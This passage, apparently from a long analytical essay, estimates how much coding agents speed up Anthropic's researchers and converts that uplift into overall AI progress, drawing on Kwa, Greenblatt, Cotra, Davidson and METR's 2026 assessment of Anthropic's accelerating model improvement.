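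The Cobb-Douglas formula with b = 0.5 would turn that 8.4x into an uplift of 2.9x. The number of releases does not measure value either, since each release may contain more than before, and new code takes time to be released. The gap is still wide enough to suggest that lines of code are a poor starting point.

Demirer and colleagues considered whether AI's wordiness could explain why the gains shrink at later stages. They argue that wordiness can't inflate the number of pull requests or releases, and that the gains also shrank for autocomplete, where a developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. They attribute the smaller gains to the human work at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release.

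Their estimate of the elasticity between code and the human work that follows it is 0.25, half of Kwa's minimum. At that value, even unlimited output from one stage multiplies the next stage's output by at most about 1.6 in their model. Putting 0.25 into Kwa's formulas gives a researcher uplift of about 2.5x, but only if people code about 270 times as fast and spend 1.5% of their time coding. Neither is believable, so an elasticity that low would mean that much of Anthropic's extra code is padding or has little value.

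The two elasticities are different quantities, however. Demirer and colleagues measure how output passes from one stage of software production to the next, holding human effort at the later stages fixed, while Kwa lets researchers move their time between coding and other work. Demirer and colleagues also fitted their figure to autocomplete alone, in a model they describe as highly stylized. Agents did better than that model predicted, probably because they also help with later stages.

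The study also checked whether people were using the extra software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat between 2024 and 2025. The share that got fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Many of these apps may be Cadillac tasks, although good new apps can also take longer than three months to attract users.

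### How far to trust the estimate

Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5x from coding agents alone. He thinks the uplift could be below 2x only if verbosity, low-value code or badly spent time had very large effects and AI helped little with anything besides code. If AI made the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, his Cobb-Douglas figure would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x. It would reach the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported in March only if AI also made everything except coding twice as fast.

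Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR and a lead author of the 2025 trial, agrees that a researcher uplift of 2x is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single number. If AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Rush argues, the real increase is closer to 2.5x than 8x, and "the argument falls apart". He also worries more than Kwa does about whose code Anthropic counted. Anthropic divides the total by the number of people who contributed code in the past twelve months, so the average can shift when different people start or stop contributing. Kwa thinks this is unlikely to distort the figure much.

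Each of Rush's corrections is within the range that Kwa himself considers possible, and none requires extreme assumptions. The table shows the results of the Cobb-Douglas formula for different coding shares after applying these corrections and Kwa's verbosity correction.

| Assumption about the new code | Growth in useful code | Coding was 1/3 of the job | Coding was 1/2 | Coding was 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
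| As valuable as the old, line for line | 8x | 2.0x | 2.8x | 4.0x |
| 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4x | 1.6x | 2.1x | 2.7x |
| 1.5 times as wordy, and half of it worthless | 2.7x | 1.4x | 1.6x | 1.9x |

Given Anthropic's code figures, about 2x is therefore a more defensible estimate of researcher uplift from coding agents than 2.5x, though anything from 1.4x to 3x is plausible. The estimate depends about as much on the share of their time researchers spent coding as on the quality of the code. Anthropic could pin down that share by asking researchers how they divided their time before they had agents. Asking how they divide it now would also help to estimate σ. If the share has hardly changed, σ is probably close to 1, whereas a sharp fall would mean that other work has become the bottleneck.

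## Converting researcher output into overall AI progress

If AI doubles what each researcher at a lab gets done, the lab's models improve less than twice as fast, because experiment compute is limited, part of the improvement comes from larger training runs, and a faster lab runs out of easy ideas sooner. Published estimates from outside Anthropic of the researcher uplift needed to double progress range from 3.5x to about 10x, largely because people account for these effects differently.

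### From researchers to software

Greenblatt put the limit on experiments into a formula in the Redwood Research essay on Mythos:

software progress multiplier = L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is the researcher uplift, and C is the lab's experiment compute as a multiple of what it would otherwise have had. The formula has the same Cobb-Douglas form that Kwa uses for coding and other work. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both labor and compute would double the pace of software improvement. Doubling labor alone would make the pace only 1.46 times as fast.

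Kwa applied the formula to the 2.83x researcher uplift he derived from Anthropic's code output. If C stays at 1, the software progress multiplier is 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Doubling software progress would take an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5x, which Kwa thinks would require AI to automate more than 90% of coding. The more cautious estimate of 2x researcher uplift gives a multiplier of 1.46, and the plausible range of 1.4x to 3x gives 1.2 to 1.8.

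### Adding the growth in training compute

Better algorithms are only part of what improves models. Cotra measures capability by "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Because the two are multiplied, their growth rates add. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs.

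Imagine that effective compute normally grows 27-fold in a year, which is three triplings: one from training compute and two from software. If software progress doubles, software contributes four triplings instead of two. The total rises from three to five, so overall progress is 1.67 times as fast. In general:

capability progress multiplier = 2/3 × software progress multiplier + 1/3

Kwa's researcher uplift of 2.83x then makes overall progress about 1.5x as fast. If the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported were a true researcher uplift, software progress would be 2.15x as fast and overall progress 1.75x as fast. Doubling overall progress would take six triplings instead of three, with five from software instead of two, so software would have to improve 2.5 times as fast as usual. By Greenblatt's formula, that requires a researcher uplift of about 5.3x.

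Kwa presented 3.5x as roughly where Anthropic would reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. But that threshold concerns overall progress, and 3.5x doubles only software progress. If Greenblatt's numbers are right, 5.3x matches the threshold better.

### Working backward from a doubling

In November 2026 Cotra worked backward from METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and calculated how much AI must be speeding up the researchers to produce that rate.

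She estimated that software would have to improve about 2.5 times as fast if it accounts for two thirds of normal progress, and about 3 times as fast if it accounts for half. She widened the range to 2–3x because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain. She then assumed that labor and experiment compute matter about equally, which gives each an exponent of 0.5. Labor would therefore have to rise by the square of the software multiplier, or about 4–9x.

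Cotra's last step allows for diminishing returns, which Greenblatt deliberately set aside. Greenblatt's formula gives the speedup at a single moment, before the lab has used up any ideas faster than usual. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies the standard economic model of research to AI, and that model includes a term for how much harder ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Labs have normally offset this difficulty by adding staff and chips. To sustain a faster pace without adding chips faster, they need labor to grow faster.

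With rough numbers, this can lead to Cotra's figure of about 10x. Kwa calculates that computing power is tripling every year, which raises research input by about 1.6 times a year (3^0.45). If software progress used to be steady while input grew at that rate, each year's worth of progress must have made the next year's worth about 1.6 times as hard. If software then improves 2.5 times as fast for four months, the lab makes ten months' worth of progress, six more than usual, and those extra six make further progress about 1.26 times as hard. Labor alone has to make up for this, and because its exponent is 0.5, it must rise by a further factor of 1.26 squared, or 1.6. This raises the required uplift from 6.25x to 10x.

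This table starts from Kwa's question and changes one thing at a time.

| Question | Software progress multiplier needed | Labor exponent | Diminishing returns | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What doubles software progress? | 2x | 0.55 | Ignored | 3.5x |
| What doubles overall progress? | 2.5x | 0.55 | Ignored | 5.3x |
| The same, with labor and compute equally important | 2.5x | 0.5 | Ignored | 6.3x |
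| The same, after four months at the faster pace | 2.5x | 0.5 | Counted | About 10x |

So "2x" can require either 3.5x or 10x. In the first three rows, moving from software to overall progress adds the most to the requirement, and changing the exponent adds little. The effect of diminishing returns depends on how long the faster pace has lasted. After a full year, the same assumptions would require about 26x.

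Cotra calls her 10x figure very uncertain. It roughly matches the 12x that Anthropic's staff informally report, but the match is weak support for either figure, since reasonable changes to her assumptions could have produced anything from 4x to well over 10x. With her exponents and no diminishing returns, a true 12x would speed up overall progress by about 2.6x, not 2x.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's findings to mean that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, with other causes explaining the rest of the doubling. They stress that this is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. By Greenblatt's numbers, speeding up overall progress by 1.7x would take a researcher uplift of about 3.7x, before any allowance for diminishing returns.

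Both directions of the calculation also assume that experiment compute grew no faster than it would have without AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that faster researchers would have given Anthropic a strong incentive to expand its experiment compute in proportion. If it did, far less uplift could explain the same progress. Under Greenblatt's formula, making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes a 5.3x labor uplift with the usual compute, but only 2.5x with 2.5 times as much compute. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

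Anthropic had an incentive to add chips, but that doesn't prove it did. The company could settle the question by publishing how it allocates its computing power, as it has proposed that labs do. Figures going back to before the acceleration would show whether experiment compute grew unusually fast.

### How much evidence there is for the exponents

Greenblatt chose the exponents 0.55 and 0.45 by judgment rather than estimating them from data. He also considers labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and says the choice makes a large difference. He limits the formula to changes in labor or compute of less than about 30x.

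| Labor exponent | Software progress from 2.83x uplift | Overall progress from 2.83x uplift | Uplift needed to double software progress | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (only compute matters) | 1x | 1x | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.3 | 1.4x | 1.2x | 10x | 21x |
| 0.5 | 1.7x | 1.5x | 4x | 6.3x |
| 0.55 | 1.8x | 1.5x | 3.5x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.1x | 1.7x | 2.7x | 3.7x |

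Converting researcher uplift into overall progress is fairly insensitive to the choice of exponents. Between exponents of 0.3 and 0.7, an uplift of 2.83x speeds up overall progress by 1.2x to 1.7x. The reverse conversion is much more sensitive, and the uplift needed to double overall progress varies almost sixfold over the same range. A measured doubling of overall progress is therefore a poor way to work out how much faster researchers have become, unless someone can narrow down the exponents.

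*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses the assumption in the top row, that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, partly because it is plausible and partly because it simplifies the mathematics. If the assumption were literally true, researchers' reports of working faster could not be evidence of faster progress.

Anthropic's claim that a doubling would take about 40x implies a labor exponent of about 0.25, assuming that the 40x refers to researcher uplift and that Anthropic weighted software as Greenblatt does. That exponent is slightly below the lowest value he finds plausible.

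Labs' spending may be evidence about the exponents in the Cobb-Douglas model, because a company that buys labor and compute in competitive markets should divide its budget between them in proportion to those exponents. Under Greenblatt's exponents, labs would spend slightly more on researchers than on experiment compute. In an online discussion of an attempt to estimate these quantities from wages, one participant thought Anthropic spent about 0.28 times as much on researchers as on compute. Taken at face value, that ratio implies a labor exponent of about 0.22.

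But the same participant guessed that doubling the number of researchers would raise output 1.5 times, while doubling the chips would raise it only 1.18 times. If those guesses were right, Anthropic should have been spending about two and a half times as much on researchers as on compute, so the actual ratio was off by a factor of nine. The participant suspected that the method's assumptions were wrong. Spending also reflects the value of hiring more people, and making existing staff faster is worth more than hiring because it requires no extra coordination. The labor exponent for researcher uplift could therefore be well above the estimate from budgets.

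A thought experiment also supports a substantial labor exponent. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to imagine a lab with the same total compute as today's labs but fewer researchers and much less time. Anyone who expects that lab to make far less algorithmic progress should also expect a lab with many fast automated researchers to make far more. The comparison can help expose inconsistent views, but the two cases may differ, because labor could matter a great deal up to today's level and much less beyond it.

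Cobb-Douglas may not be the right form. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) instead uses the CES function, where σ now measures how easily labor can replace compute. If σ is below 1, adding labor alone can raise progress only up to a limit, which Greenblatt's formula doesn't have.

### Faster engineering alone

Before the Mythos essay, Greenblatt had made a more skeptical argument about research engineering, the part of the job that AI speeds up most. In 2025 he guessed that AI systems able to complete self-contained engineering tasks of about eight hours roughly half the time would make engineers about twice as fast. He thought a speedup of more than 4x would be hard to reach with such systems.

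His conversion had an extra step because engineering is only part of research labor. He gave engineering an exponent of 0.7, so doubling its speed was equivalent to having 1.6 times as much research labor. With a labor exponent of 0.6, software progress became about 1.3 times as fast. After he allowed for training compute, overall progress was 1.2 times as fast. Quadrupling engineering speed made overall progress only 1.5 times as fast, and he described both results as somewhat generous.

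Greenblatt checked his exponents against *AI 2027*, which put the speedup from fully automated coding at 5x. His formula gave 5.5x, but he acknowledged that the scenario's figure came from a similar method, so the agreement adds little support. At the time, he put software's share of AI progress at about 55%, compared with two thirds in the later essay. That change alone lowers the uplift needed for a doubling from 6.6x to 5.3x.

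His forecast turned out too low. He expected AI to be speeding up overall progress by only about 1.1x some 16 months later, around the end of 2026, well short of what METR found at Anthropic. This doesn't show that his conversion was wrong, because he may have underestimated how fast AI would improve or how much it would help with work other than engineering. He had also allowed that AI might speed up progress in ways unlike human labor, such as by generating huge amounts of better training data.

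### What researchers told Forethought

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports the views of five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. In March 2024, interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company would then have 900 times as much labor, but its compute for experiments and training would keep growing at the usual rate.

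Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already queued for chips, so more labor would not help enormously. For small experiments, though, writing the code usually took longer than running it.

Forethought summarized the answers as progress 2 to 20 times as fast. The researchers also estimated how much faster the experimental part of a project would go with particular improvements.

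| Researcher | Overall pace of progress | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x at first, 3x in the long run | 1.3x | 1.15x | 1.05x |
| 2 | 3.3x | 1.5–2x | Less than from fixing bugs | More than from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 20x | 2–5x | 2–4x | 10x |
| 4 | 10x at first, then about 3x | 2–5x | 2–5x | Very large |
| 5 | 3x at first, 5–10x in the long run | 1.05x | 1.1–1.15x | 1.15–1.2x |

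Even the higher estimates are far below 900x, so all five expected strongly diminishing returns to labor alone. If the 900-fold increase counts in full, a pace of 2x to 20x corresponds to labor exponents of 0.1 to 0.44, all below Greenblatt's 0.55. If only the 30-fold gain in thinking speed counts, the exponents range from 0.2 to 0.88. The truth should lie between these cases, since extra copies help, but less than extra speed. The interviews therefore can't confirm or rule out 0.55. The scenario is also far more extreme than any uplift the labs report today.

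The sample was also small, and Forethought found the researchers through its own professional contacts. Forethought thinks their views best represent people who expect fairly rapid progress. In a later model, it estimated that full automation of AI research would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8 times. That estimate relies partly on surveys of researchers and a Cobb-Douglas model, so it is not an independent check on the exponents.

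### Getting more from the same chips

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, examined the case for a hard compute limit in his 2025 essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* The research group Epoch AI had pointed to American manufacturing, where one study estimated σ between labor and equipment at about 0.7. Davidson calculated that if AI research worked the same way, even unlimited labor could speed up software progress only about sixfold. The limit would be twofold at a σ of 0.5 and about 32-fold at 0.83.

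Davidson thinks manufacturing is a poor guide because researchers can often learn what they need from a smaller experiment, while a factory can't replace most of its machines with smaller ones. Researchers can also design experiments better, stop unpromising ones early and find improvements that need little compute, such as better tools around a finished model. More efficient algorithms also let a lab run more experiments at the same capability on the same chips.

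A skeptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers can run fewer such experiments than they could ten years ago. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

Greenblatt raised a related objection to the manufacturing comparison. He estimated that over 13 years, the compute available for AI experiments had varied by about eight orders of magnitude, while labor had grown by only three or four. Davidson's calculation of the ceilings assumes that the two are in balance today, which Greenblatt thought would be a remarkable coincidence. He also thought it obvious that more labor would have produced serious gains a few years ago, when labs had a hundredth of today's compute.

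But results from small experiments can fail to hold at larger scales. One of Forethought's interviewees said that training a model on human feedback works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. In a discussion of the slow-lab thought experiment, a critic said that many ideas look promising on small budgets and then fail at larger scales, which is why frontier labs test them in conditions close to a real training run. AI could help researchers predict which small-scale results will carry over, but confirming all of those predictions would take a lot of compute.

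In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that some improvements pay off fully only in large training runs. He expects this to be a small drag, given how he thinks labs measure algorithmic progress. The drag also matters less while labs are enlarging their training runs every year than it would if their chip supply stopped growing.

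Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that Anthropic's recent progress counts against the most extreme version of the bottleneck view, in which extra labor barely helps unless compute also grows faster. That progress doesn't test his preferred view that compute may cap the speedup at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks.

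The more tightly compute limits progress, the more researchers must have sped up to produce the same doubling. Under Davidson's ceiling for σ = 0.5, software could never improve more than twice as fast without extra compute, so overall progress could speed up by at most 1.67x, and AI labor alone could not have caused a doubling. If σ were about 0.7, AI labor alone could have caused one, but only with a researcher uplift of about 11x instead of the 6.3x that Cobb-Douglas gives with equal exponents.

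## Checking the reports against the measured pace of progress

If AI makes a lab's researchers much faster, the lab's models should be improving faster than they used to. An evaluator can test this without asking researchers how fast they feel, which avoids the main weakness of self-reports. But models can also improve faster for other reasons, so the evaluator has to explain the change as well as measure it. METR tried to do both at Anthropic in autumn 2026.

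### How METR assessed Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also gave them its forecasts of a future model's performance.

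METR analyzed benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not try the models itself. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to them. METR's conclusions therefore rest on the company's records and what staff told it.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). It does accept free use of the companies' models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in the future if it criticized a company's redactions. On the other hand, Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration,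 so it was probably not looking to confirm what it already believed.

### The measured acceleration

METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI designed the ECI to put models on one scale even when they have taken different tests. The index assigns each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. It chooses the values that best fit this formula:

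expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. One point on the scale has no natural meaning, but a steady rise in the index roughly corresponds to exponential growth in the length of the tasks a model can complete. If the index starts to rise twice as fast, that length should double in about half the time.

METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it accounts only for the uncertainty in each model's score, not for METR's choice of which models to include.

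The result also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Suppose that a lab's best model scores 50% on benchmark A one year, 50% on the harder benchmark B the next year, and 50% on the still harder benchmark C the year after that. The pace of progress was steady if B lies halfway between A and C in difficulty, but it doubled if C is twice as far from B as B is from A. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well.

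| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9x (interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |

The overall judgment in the last row also draws on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Most, but not all, of the METR team agreed with the judgment. It applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that somebody can grade. METR is uncertain how far the gains extend to messier work.

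### Anthropic's threshold and its own estimates

Anthropic has a formal reason to track the same quantity. According to Cotra, the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI":

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research.
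- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic's public position moved toward this threshold within seven months.

| When | Where | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview system card | Well short of a doubling |
| August 2026 | Public Risk Report | Significantly faster, but less than 2x |
| August 2026 | Private version of the same report | Central estimate just below 2x, though more than 2x was plausible |
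| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5x |
| By early November 2026 | System card for a Haiku model | About 1.7x |
| November 2026 | Filing for its stock market listing | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |

These figures measure different things, so they don't form a single series. In August, as Benzinga reported, Anthropic was comparing the pace of its research with how fast the work would go without AI. METR's 1.9x is the pace of model improvement relative to an earlier period, so it includes every cause of the change.

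In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said only that AI had not yet sped up research "by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company said it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that exceeding 2x overall seemed plausible. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

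The public wording was accurate as a best guess, and 1.97x came from a single indicator. But outside readers could not know that the best guess was so close to 2x. Anthropic did say publicly that it was less confident than before, because models were reaching the top of its most concrete tests. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

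Anthropic's April judgment is harder to reconcile with METR's result. If Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, they were already doing so in April, when the company judged that it was well short of a doubling. Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic was trying to isolate AI's effect, while METR thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic also had fewer models to fit a trend to in April, so the faster pace may have been hard to see.

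Cotra concludes from METR's assessment and the text of the policy that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. That reading is reasonable but depends on the baseline. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered much, while METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025 and warned that this may have been an unusually slow period for Anthropic. If the company had once sustained a pace 20% above that average, 1.9x would become about 1.6x. The policy also concerns overall capabilities, and benchmarks of well-specified tasks cover only part of these.

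### Did computing power grow faster?

Larger training runs make better models, but they explain an acceleration only if computing power began to grow faster than before. METR, which saw Anthropic's training compute for each domain, was confident that this had not happened. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Growth at a constant fourfold rate would not by itself make progress speed up. These public totals also presumably include the chips that serve customers, so they can't show how training compute changed.

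METR's statement doesn't cover the compute used for experiments, which is the basis of Tadepalli's argument that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Anthropic could have given experiments a growing share of its chips even while total spending grew at its usual rate. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its chips between capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR reached any conclusion. Even that check might not have separated experiments from the main training runs.

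### A single jump with Mythos

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, belongs to a larger class of models than the Opus series. It may have raised the index once, without a lasting change in the pace of improvement. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several versions of this explanation. The high score might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging on the ECI. Anthropic might also have increased training compute by an unusual amount, bringing forward gains that it couldn't keep repeating. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested to Todd that it was about five times larger.

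Anthropic's figures from the spring fit a jump quite well. Its models through Claude Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months of progress at the old rate. The next Opus model, 4.7, scored only 1.0 point above the trend. If AI had been speeding up all of Anthropic's research by then, a reader might have expected Opus 4.7 to do better.

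The unreleased models weaken this explanation. Mowshowitz says they rule out a step at Mythos on an otherwise unchanged trend, because scores kept climbing at the faster rate. He accepts that the public models alone could be read that way. METR dated each model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, so models the company never released are on the same timeline as the others.

There could also have been both a jump and a steeper trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways. With a jump at Mythos, the trend afterwards is 1.63 times as steep as before. Starting the new trend ten weeks later, to give researchers time to learn to use the model and train something with it, raises this to 1.69. So a jump could explain part of the 1.9x, but most of the acceleration remains.

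These alternative fits use few models, each with a wide margin of error, and dprkay acknowledges that the apparent bend could be noise. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently. A trend of 1.6x to 1.7x after a one-time jump is about as defensible an estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving now as METR's 1.9x.

Training compute makes the jump harder to interpret. If Mythos was much larger than earlier models, it should have used more compute, yet METR found no acceleration in compute. As one possible explanation, dprkay suggests that Mythos was on the long-term compute trend while the later Opus models were well below it. Outsiders can't check this without Anthropic's compute figures.

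### Better models or better test scores?

A benchmark index can rise faster because a lab trains its models more heavily on the kinds of tasks in benchmarks. The lower estimate of 1.4x, from the analysis that included other developers' models, is relevant to this possibility, but METR saw two ways to interpret it. The Anthropic-only analysis may understate Anthropic's earlier progress, in which case 1.9x is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores are misleading and Anthropic's own trend is the better guide.

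Epoch AI found a sign that gains depend on what labs train for. Progress on its other metrics sped up when reasoning models appeared, but an index based on WeirdML V2, a machine learning benchmark, followed a single linear trend throughout. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. The result shows that an acceleration on one set of tests need not appear on another. Research at a frontier lab usually offers more attempts and plenty of tools, so the steady trend on WeirdML doesn't rule out that models have become more useful there.

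Saturation is a separate problem. When several models score near 100% on a benchmark, small differences in their scores are weak evidence about capability, so the index depends more on the few tests that remain hard. METR lists the growing saturation of Anthropic's benchmarks among the weaknesses of its estimate. dprkay adds that people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models, which might make an index rise in a straight line regardless of the models' true progress.

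Epoch AI's public index, the ECI, compares many developers' models but can include only those that outsiders can test. Anthropic's internal index, the AECI, also includes its unreleased models, which made a large difference to the trend, but Anthropic supplies the scores. METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, so it can't confirm whether OpenAI, which has its own internal index, is accelerating by a similar amount.

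Labs' records of ordinary work show less progress than benchmark projections do. The gap Naam found in OpenAI's logs is slightly larger at Google, where the projected task length is 41 times the length in the company's own data. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections implied. The length of tasks models complete in real work could still be growing faster than it did in 2024, even if it is far below the projections. But Naam's comparison is a good reason not to assume that a doubling on benchmarks doubles the pace of improvement in the work researchers delegate.

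### The acceleration of 2024

AI progress had already sped up once, before coding agents could have helped much. Epoch AI dates that acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Labs were also using more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. These changes came within a few months of one another, so Epoch AI can't say which mattered most.

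According to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's data, the length of task that models could complete grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. This earlier acceleration cut the doubling time from roughly 7.6 months to 3.6, so the pace slightly more than doubled. A new training method can therefore produce an acceleration as large as the one METR found at Anthropic, without AI doing the research.

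METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so it includes much of this earlier acceleration, and the 1.9x is in addition to whatever Anthropic had gained from that acceleration by October 2025. But if Anthropic adopted the new methods later or more slowly than its competitors, some of the methods' effect could have come after October 2025. That would be consistent with both Anthropic's slow period before then and the smaller estimate of 1.4x when METR included other developers.

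Gains from expanding reinforcement learning should eventually fade. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending and could no longer grow so quickly. dprkay thinks that share is now so high that it may be impossible to double again. If Anthropic keeps up the faster pace after reinforcement learning stops expanding, it will be harder to attribute the acceleration to reinforcement learning.

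### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR's best guess is that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. A pace 1.9 times the old one is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI alone would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast, the same figure Lifland, Halstead and colleagues took from METR's findings.

The 80% figure is a subjective judgment that METR calls substantially uncertain. It concerns why progress remains fast in October 2026, not why it first sped up. Cotra reports that the material Anthropic redacted includes METR's reasons for crediting AI.

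The remaining public evidence is mostly testimony. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Faster coding could plausibly improve a model this way, but the account doesn't show how many of the extra ideas worked. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. Hiring could explain an acceleration only if the number of researchers began to grow faster, and dprkay's figure for that growth, 1.5 to 2 times a year, is a guess.

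Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI. One of them told METR that they favored a particular explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted it. Readers can't tell whether this was a fringe opinion or a serious alternative to METR's explanation.

METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described early "signs of life." For now, the 80% mostly reflects AI helping people do research.

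### What the redactions hide

The redactions cover most of METR's key evidence and include important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. According to METR, Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic cofounder who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

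Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its full case is stronger than the public one. The full case that an acceleration exists may be stronger, since METR relied on several kinds of evidence besides AECI. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret it. The redacted evidence therefore shouldn't make an outsider much more confident in the precise figures of 2x and 80%. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report, which would at least let somebody outside METR examine the reasoning.

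### What the measured pace adds to self-reports

The measured pace of progress puts a loose limit on how far staff reports of their own speedup can be believed. METR took the twelvefold gain from informal Slack polls in October, in which employees voted with emoji about the most capable internal model. METR treated the answers as very loose evidence. If Anthropic's models had been improving at their old rate, a true twelvefold gain in research output would have been very hard to believe. But the pace has probably risen substantially, so the polls are harder to dismiss.

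The limit is loose because small differences in the pace of progress correspond to large differences in researchers' speed. If AI caused the whole acceleration and Greenblatt's formula is right, a 1.4x acceleration implies a researcher uplift of about 2.4x, and 1.9x implies about 4.7x. METR's full range of 1.1x to 2.9x implies uplifts from 1.3x to almost 12x. Nearly every figure that Anthropic's staff or their critics have proposed falls within that range of uplifts, so we can't use the index to tell which of them is right.

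METR's explanation of the acceleration is not fully independent of self-reports. AECI measures the change in pace without them, but the judgment that AI caused most of the acceleration draws partly on interviews with the same staff whose impressions are in question.

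## Turning a measured speedup into a changed timeline

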